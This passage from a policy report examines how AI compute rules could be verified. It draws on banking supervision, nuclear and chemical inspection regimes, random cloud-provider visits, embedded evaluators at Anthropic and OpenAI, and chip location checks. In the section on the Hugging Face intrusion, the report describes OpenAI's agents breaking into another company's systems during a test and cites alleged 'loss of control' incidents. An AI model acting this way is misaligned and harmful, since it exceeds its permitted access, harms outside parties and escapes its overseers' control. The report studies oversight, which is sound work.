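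The EU went further in banking by giving the European Central Bank (ECB) direct supervision of the euro area's most important banks, including most of those with assets above €30 billion. Since this began in November 2014, national supervisors have continued to oversee smaller banks, of which there are about 2,000, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them. The ECB directly supervises more than 110 banks, which hold over 80% of the area's banking assets. The EU made the change partly because several national supervisors had been slow to admit how weak their own banks were during the euro crisis. Governments also wanted a common fund that could rescue banks, and those that would pay most of the cost did not want to rely on the national supervisors of the banks being rescued.

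Money laundering provided another reason to distrust national supervision. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through Danske Bank's small Estonian branch. Danish and Estonian supervisors were each responsible for part of the business. In 2019, staff at the European Banking Authority proposed finding that both countries' supervisors had broken EU law. The authority's board, made up of national supervisors, rejected the proposal. The EU has since created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which from 2028 will directly supervise up to 40 high-risk financial companies that operate in at least six member states.

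| Field | Companies the center supervises | Why it took them over |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | None, though a board of national regulators can overrule the lead regulator | National regulators kept control |
| Banks | The largest and most important in the euro area | National supervisors had been lenient, and countries would share the cost of rescues |
| Money laundering, from 2028 | Up to 40 high-risk companies active in several countries | National supervisors had missed large cross-border schemes |
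| Online platforms | Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Their effects cross borders, and the largest are hard for one country to supervise |
| General-purpose AI models | All developers that place them on the EU market | The EU gave the Commission this role from the start |

For compute rules, the ECB's arrangement is the most useful precedent. The ECB forms a joint team for each large bank from its own staff and the national supervisor's, and puts one of its own officials in charge. The national staff contribute local knowledge but don't control the case. An AI authority could do the same for the few developers that train the largest models, and leave smaller developers to national bodies.

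A central authority that supervised only large developers directly would have to define "large" carefully. If central supervision began at 10^26 operations, a developer could stay under a friendly national regulator by understating its compute, which is the figure the central authority needs to check. The number of chips a developer owns or rents would be a better criterion because suppliers and cloud providers also have records of it.

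The change in banking supervision came after a financial crisis, and the change in anti-money-laundering supervision came after a series of scandals. An authority that waited for similar proof about AI might get it only after a national body had overlooked a dangerous model. But a central authority won't necessarily be strict, because it too can want its region's companies to succeed.

### Nuclear safeguards

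The nuclear inspection system uses both national bodies and international inspectors. It is based on INFCIRC/153, a model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1972 for countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each country must keep a system that accounts for its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the accounts with its own measurements and observations.

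The basic calculation compares what a plant should have with what inspectors find:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60. It should end the year with 480. If it measures only 476, four kilograms are unaccounted for, which is half of the eight that the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. The gap could be a theft or a measurement error, so inspectors would investigate.

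A national body could account for chips as it would for plutonium, recording deliveries as receipts and sales or scrapped chips as shipments. Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium. But a plutonium account tracks the dangerous material itself, while a chip account doesn't track how the chips are used, so it can balance even during an illegal training run. The national body would therefore also have to account for chip-hours, and international inspectors would have to test those records.

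Under the model agreement, the IAEA decides how often to inspect a country partly by considering how good its accounting system is and how independent plant operators are from that system. This gives countries a reason to keep good accounts, because reliable ones can mean fewer inspections. A compute authority could similarly reduce its inspections in countries whose records repeatedly matched its own.

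The IAEA's workload is manageable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. But the inspected country keeps some control. It can object to individual inspectors and gets advance notice of most routine inspections, though the agreement allows some without warning.

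Inspectors who start from a country's own accounts can miss what it hides, as happened in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings at a site they visited. In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. A compute treaty that checked only declared data centers could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

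Another limit of independent inspectors is that they can detect violations but still depend on governments to punish them, a difficulty Hamilton would have recognized. In 1992, IAEA measurements suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency could report the refusal to the UN Security Council, but it could not force its way in or impose a penalty.

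The EU has a more direct system for its own members. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the Commission employs nuclear inspectors who have access to sites, records and staff in every member country. The IAEA also checks nuclear material there. European governments have accepted central inspectors in sensitive private facilities for decades, a useful precedent for a European compute inspectorate.

### Chemical weapons

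The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives national bodies a larger role in private industry. Each member must set up a national authority and pass laws that make the treaty's bans binding on people and companies. Chemical companies typically report what they make and use to the national authority, which compiles the country's declaration. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends its own inspectors to check a selection of declared sites. It has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

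Under a compute treaty, the national authority could collect declarations from data centers and handle legal demands on cloud providers. It would be the international inspectors' first contact in the country but would not decide whether the declarations were true. This would be cheaper than sending international officials to every company, though inspectors could still miss important sites if the national declaration were incomplete.

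The Convention addresses incomplete declarations through challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a suspicious site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it, so on paper a country has little chance of keeping inspectors out of a site it wants to protect.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The power to request one may have deterred some violations, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think countries avoid accusing a violator that has a powerful ally. They suggest that anomalies in compute data should trigger inspections automatically, so no government has to make the accusation. That would remove one political obstacle, but governments could still argue over how sensitive the trigger should be or refuse to admit the inspectors.

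American law already allows such a refusal. When Congress implemented the Convention in 1998, it let the president deny any inspection that might threaten national security, even though the treaty gives members no general right to do so. A government that regarded its leading AI developer as a strategic asset could want the same exception in a compute treaty.

### Who inspects under arms control treaties

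Many arms control treaties have relied on the parties to inspect each other rather than on an institution such as the IAEA or the OPCW. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 methods of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

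Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side had a strong reason to look carefully and could expect retaliation if it kept the other's inspectors out.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference partly by the number of inspection teams required. Two countries that inspect each other need two teams. If 50 countries each inspected all the others, they would need 50 × 49, or 2,450 teams. An institution could send one team to each country, for a total of 50. Its findings are also harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation. Institutions were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, probably because they could spread the cost of the equipment over many sites.

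The figures come from a blog post written after a two-day research event, and they show how often negotiators chose each arrangement, not how well it worked. They also count methods rather than treaties, so a treaty with many separate checks affects the percentages more. Still, they give reason not to treat the IAEA as the only model. An agreement between just the United States and China would probably start with each side inspecting the other, whereas a treaty with dozens of members would have good reason to create an inspectorate.

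A country can also monitor others from outside with its own satellites and sensors. Ten of the treaty provisions in the data forbid interference with such monitoring, all of them in two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that a larger AI treaty protect it too. That would help a country with good satellites if it suspected the central inspectorate of being too lenient. Countries without good satellites would depend on the inspectorate or on an ally.

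### Certifying countries instead of companies

Another approach leaves inspection to national bodies and has an international organization judge whether they do it well. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify a country's system of regulation, not its companies or AI projects. To be certified, a country would need rules that met international standards and a regulator that enforced them.

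Trade would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certification could require a country to ban imports of goods made using uncertified countries' AI and to ban sales of AI chips to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, suggests that a few major countries could start the organization and that others would join to avoid losing trade.

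The proposal borrows from organizations that already oversee national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air safety and audits how well countries enforce them, but each country licenses its own airlines. The Financial Action Task Force assesses national controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, so governments usually try hard to get off the lists.

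A small organization could do this work, since it would have to understand national regulators rather than inspect every data center. Governments might also accept it more readily than foreign inspectors at their developers' offices. The chip ban would be the more practical penalty, because suppliers already need to know where they send advanced chips. The import ban would be much harder to apply, because a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design the brakes.

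### A country that protects its leading developer

Suppose a certified country has a strict compute law and a well-staffed regulator, but its government has quietly told the regulator to leave the leading developer alone. The developer then completes the unreported run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Auditors from the international organization read the law, interview officials and review a sample of the regulator's cases. If the regulator never opened a file on the developer, the sample cannot include one. The country keeps its certificate, and the international organization still faces Hamilton's problem despite the audit.

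To find the breach, the organization would have to repeat some of the regulator's work, as the colleges did with the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. It could choose a few large data centers itself, compare their chip-hours with the national records and look for runs that the regulator had missed. It would need the right to enter at least a sample of sites. The organization would still be certifying countries, but it would no longer have to rely on a country's own account of what its developers had done.

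The government could also claim that the run was for the military. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they think it needs different rules. That exclusion makes agreement easier, but a government could use it to protect its most capable developer. A narrower exclusion could require the government to declare its total military compute, even if it kept the purpose secret. Inspectors could then at least check that the government had not counted civilian runs as military.

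Even with proof, the other countries might not want to withdraw the certificate. Suppose a large country expects to gain $100 billion by protecting its developer. It sees a 50% chance that evidence will emerge and, if it does, a 10% chance that the other countries will act. Its chance of losing certification is then 5%, so the loss would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter it. If a smaller country expects to gain $10 billion and sees the same chance of evidence emerging, but an 80% chance that the others will act on it, its chance of losing certification is 40%, and a loss above $25 billion would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why the same penalty could deter one country and not another.

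A chip ban would seriously threaten countries that import their advanced chips, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. It would be less of a threat to the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or to China, which already faces American export controls and is developing its own. Hamilton expected that a large state that broke the rules would win over some of its neighbors. A large country today could offer its allies chips or access to its models if they voted to keep it certified.

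The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia that year despite Ukraine's request. The case is an imperfect test of certification because it involved a war as well as financial controls, but it suggests that members can hesitate to use the strongest penalty against a major economy.

Countries may find it easier to exclude one company's product than to exclude a whole country. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European regulators normally relied heavily on American certification of Boeing's designs, but they later made their own checks before letting the 737 MAX fly again. They could set American certification aside for one model without banning all American aircraft.

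The AI Act gives the EU a similar option. The Commission can restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it without the home government's permission, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that wanted European customers would have a reason to answer the AI Office's questions even if its own government never asked any. But the threat would have little effect on a developer that kept the model for its own use or sold it only at home.

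## How can providers, auditors and state inspectors be combined?

An authority can use cloud providers and inspectors to check each other. In such a system, providers keep records and report every customer with enough chips to matter. The authority compares these reports with developers' declarations and with chip sales. Inspectors visit the sites where the figures disagree and some chosen at random. The providers' records cover the time between visits, and providers have a reason to keep them honest because inspectors may come.

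### What the authority compares

If both providers in the running example had to report large customers, the authority could add up the developer's chips, about 23,000 H100s at each provider, and ask the developer why it had declared no run. The authority would need to send an inspector only if the explanation was poor.

The authority can check providers' records against chip sales, much as it could check a country's data centers against import records. If suppliers say they have delivered 60,000 advanced chips to a provider whose records cover 40,000, the authority can send someone to look for the other 20,000.

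Neither comparison works against a provider that lies consistently. It could record the developer's 23,000 chips under the names of several ordinary customers, each too small to require reporting. The number of chips would match the deliveries, and the developer would have made no declaration that the provider's records could contradict. The authority's files would therefore give inspectors no reason to visit that site.

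### Why some visits must be random

If inspectors visited only sites that had been flagged by a warning, a provider could avoid inspection by never reporting any customers. The authority couldn't tell whether such a provider had no large customers or was hiding one. With random visits, a provider's chance of an inspection doesn't depend on what it reports.

Suppose there are 50 providers and the authority can make 10 unannounced checks a year, each at a different provider. Each provider then has a 20% chance of a visit in any year. If the authority makes a fresh draw every year, the chance of at least one visit in five years is:

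1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

About 16 of the 50 providers would go five years without a visit. The authority could instead visit each provider exactly once in five years, but a provider visited in the first year would then know that no inspector was coming for the next four.

Inspectors may also visit and find nothing. If a visit has an 80% chance of exposing a hidden customer, the chance of detection is 16% a year, or 58% over five years. A provider that hides a customer for only one year has a 16% chance of being caught, so with $2 billion in profit at stake, as in the earlier calculation, the penalty would have to exceed $12.5 billion to deter it.

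Random visits also help the authority estimate how many providers are cheating, though ten visits a year give only a rough estimate. If 12 of the 50 providers were hiding a customer, ten perfect inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only two were cheating, inspectors would have a 64% chance of missing both in a given year, and about a 10% chance of missing both for five years in a row.

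An authority will want to visit some providers more often, such as those that own shares in their largest customer. The table shows three ways to divide the same 10 visits among the 50 providers, assuming that 10 of them are risky.

| How the authority divides its visits | Risky provider: chance in one year | Risky provider: chance in five years | Other provider: chance in one year | Other provider: chance in five years |
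|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all | 20% | 67% | 20% | 67% |
| Risky providers three times as likely | 43% | 94% | 14% | 54% |
| Risky providers only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tripling the weight of the risky providers seems worthwhile, because the others still have a better than even chance of a visit within five years. If inspectors visited only the risky ones, a developer would know to hide its run among the other 40, provided that they had enough chips. The authority should base the weights on facts that a provider can't easily change, such as the number of chips its suppliers have delivered. It should also budget separately for random visits, so that a year with many warnings doesn't use them up.

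### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Private auditors and evaluators could examine developers directly. Illinois SB 315 will require AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. A 90-day run could start and finish between two audits, so an auditor would have to rely on the developer's records. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the audits will also have the weakness that ruined Gujarat's old system.

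An embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the company, could see a run while it is in progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. On 29 September, both companies and several others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders see and publish.

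By early December 2026, both companies had let evaluators in, on different terms:

| Evaluators | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit, at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, though AI companies give it free use of their models | The public, after redactions that METR can openly dispute | Six staff have had employee-like access since October |
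| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with limited rights to publish so far | Early stage |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | OpenAI, and the public after redactions | OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November |
| State inspectors, for comparison | The authority | The authority, perhaps from fees | The authority | No compute inspectorate yet |

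METR's six staff at Anthropic have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

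OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. No evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

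Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell the public that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

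### How independent are the evaluators?

SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a serious check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a research center with some employees of AI companies. But it doesn't depend on fees from those companies. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

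METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence of its independence, because it included a criticism that an evaluator afraid of losing access might have left out. In a separate review that ended in October, METR's staff spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they concluded the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

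However, outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but not from a public authority bound to secrecy.

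Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In Gujarat, a central fund was part of the system that made auditors more honest.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But the state appoints those supervisors, and a bank can't replace them with people it prefers. An authority could make evaluators more like bank supervisors by choosing them from an approved list, paying them from a levy on developers and receiving their full reports. The developer could keep its right to redact the public version.

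### What evaluators could add to a compute rule

Evaluators could help most with in-house compute, which no outside provider sees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR felt confident that faster progress at Anthropic had not come from faster growth in training compute, so METR must have had useful information about that compute. It also learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. An authority enforcing the example rule would want to know about such training runs.

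At present, the authority might not learn the compute total for a large run from a public report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, so the company might redact them. A law could require evaluators to confirm the total for each large run to the authority in confidence.

A harder problem is that an evaluator may not know what the company has left out. Anthropic gave METR the code names of the three models. To rule out a fourth, METR would have had to compare all of the company's chips with the jobs those chips had run. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it would have little chance of discovering another run that nobody mentioned. The current evaluators are there to study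 how models behave, so a compute authority would have to add the accounting of chips and jobs to their task.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI investigated, as did two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

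Compute records would almost certainly not have revealed the intrusion. METR's August report counted about 700 agents that took part. Even if each had its own server with eight H100s, together they would have used about 0.3% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in December 2025. The agents were also part of a test that OpenAI had intended to run, so the records would have shown chips doing an expected kind of work.

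An inspector at the data center would have found the correct chips in the correct locations. To learn what had happened, investigators needed the agents' transcripts and people who could explain the test. An official with a legal right to both could have done METR's work, but only after someone had reported the incident. To discover such incidents, a state needs a duty to report them and a way for victims to complain, and a compute rule provides neither.

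California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the number is right, outsiders had missed most of the incidents.

### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help to report where it is. Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key stored inside them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns an authenticated reply. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

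greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply after three milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometers, which is consistent with a data center just across the border in Malaysia. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip in China can't be made to appear near Singapore.

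The check fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another computer could then answer from the permitted place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. Chips can also fail to answer for more ordinary reasons, such as repairs or network faults. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline at any time, 1,000 wouldn't answer, and a smuggler could remove 200 without making that number look odd. An inspector would have to check whether the chips that didn't answer were still there.

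Location checks would not reveal the run in the running example, so the authority would need chips that also reported how their owners used them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers features that record a chip's activity in a protected form. These features could give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip has done, but the technology has unsolved problems, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably design and test one kind of separate secure processor in under two years and add it to existing chips.

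### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would make chip makers track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defense bill had not yet become law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

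Nvidia plans to track some customers' chips even though the law does not yet require it. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays. Nvidia could use it to confirm chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, and plans its own visits too.

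The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. A year earlier, the five leading developers alone were using computing power equal to 6.13 million H100s, so the software didn't cover most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Refusing may still carry a commercial penalty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

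Nvidia has long opposed going further. It says chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong objection to a remote off switch, since one stolen code might stop thousands of chips, but a weaker one to a location check, which needs only a signed reply and doesn't let anyone control the chip.

### Depending on chip makers instead

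Relying on these checks would make an authority less dependent on cloud providers but more dependent on chip makers. Nvidia earns its money from the companies it would have to report. It also designs the chips and supplies the software, so an authority might be unable to detect a flaw in either. A security flaw in a common chip could affect sites all over the world, while a cloud provider that lies affects its own sites. The arrangement helps least with a developer such as Google, which designs its own chips.

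Chip makers are still useful as a second source, because their interests differ from those of providers. A provider may lose years of rent by reporting a customer, while a chip maker has already been paid by the time a chip is smuggled, though it may lose future orders. A data center that wanted to hide missing chips would have to deceive both the authority and the chip maker, or get the chip maker's help.

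The authority could reduce its dependence by running the servers that send the signals and receiving the replies directly. It could also have its own experts try to break the chips' security, and have inspectors count a random sample of chips by hand. If the software placed all 300 chips in a sample at a site and inspectors found only 290, the authority would have evidence that 10 chips were missing and that the software had located them wrongly.

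### Three cases

The right mixture depends on who owns the chips and where they are.

| | Developer that rents from an independent provider | Developer with in-house compute | Data center abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts the compute? | The provider | The developer | The data center |
| What tests the count? | Chip sales, the developer's declaration, random visits | Chip purchases, embedded evaluators, frequent visits | Suppliers' questions, location checks, visits if the host country agrees |
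| What could go wrong? | The provider protects a valuable customer | Everyone with daily access works for the developer or is there by its permission | The chips are in place but the customer is a front |

With an independent provider, the authority can leave most of the counting to others and spend its time comparing reports. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the provider reports 60% of breaches, comparing its chips with its chip-hours exposes 30% of the rest, and random visits expose 16% of what remains. About 24% of breaches (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.84) would then escape all three checks. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a provider that falsifies its records would weaken the comparison too, so the true figure would probably be higher.

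For in-house compute, the authority loses the first of these checks, and the chance that a breach escapes detection rises to 0.7 × 0.84, or 59%. To bring it back to 24%, visits would have to expose about 66% of the breaches that the other check misses. If each visit has an 80% chance of exposing a breach, every site needs an 83% chance of a visit each year, compared with 20% for the providers in the earlier example. In practice, an authority should visit nearly every large in-house site at least once a year or station people there. Evaluators could reduce the number of visits, but only if the developer couldn't choose them or end their access.

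Location checks could save inspectors a lot of time at data centers abroad. BIS's officers abroad average two or three visits a week, and an officer who didn't have to count every chip could spend the visit on customer accounts, which matter more under the remote access rule. Nvidia plans to apply the rule's requirements worldwide, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, but its new software requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, so it would not cover a data center that an American company owns in Malaysia.

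The authority may not be able to make random visits abroad. If the host country must approve each visit, it can delay the ones it dislikes, so the sample would no longer be random. The two governments could agree in advance on a yearly number of visits and let the authority pick the sites at random. Without such an agreement, the authority would depend more on informants inside the data center. A bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines in export cases and require BIS to investigate credible reports within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.
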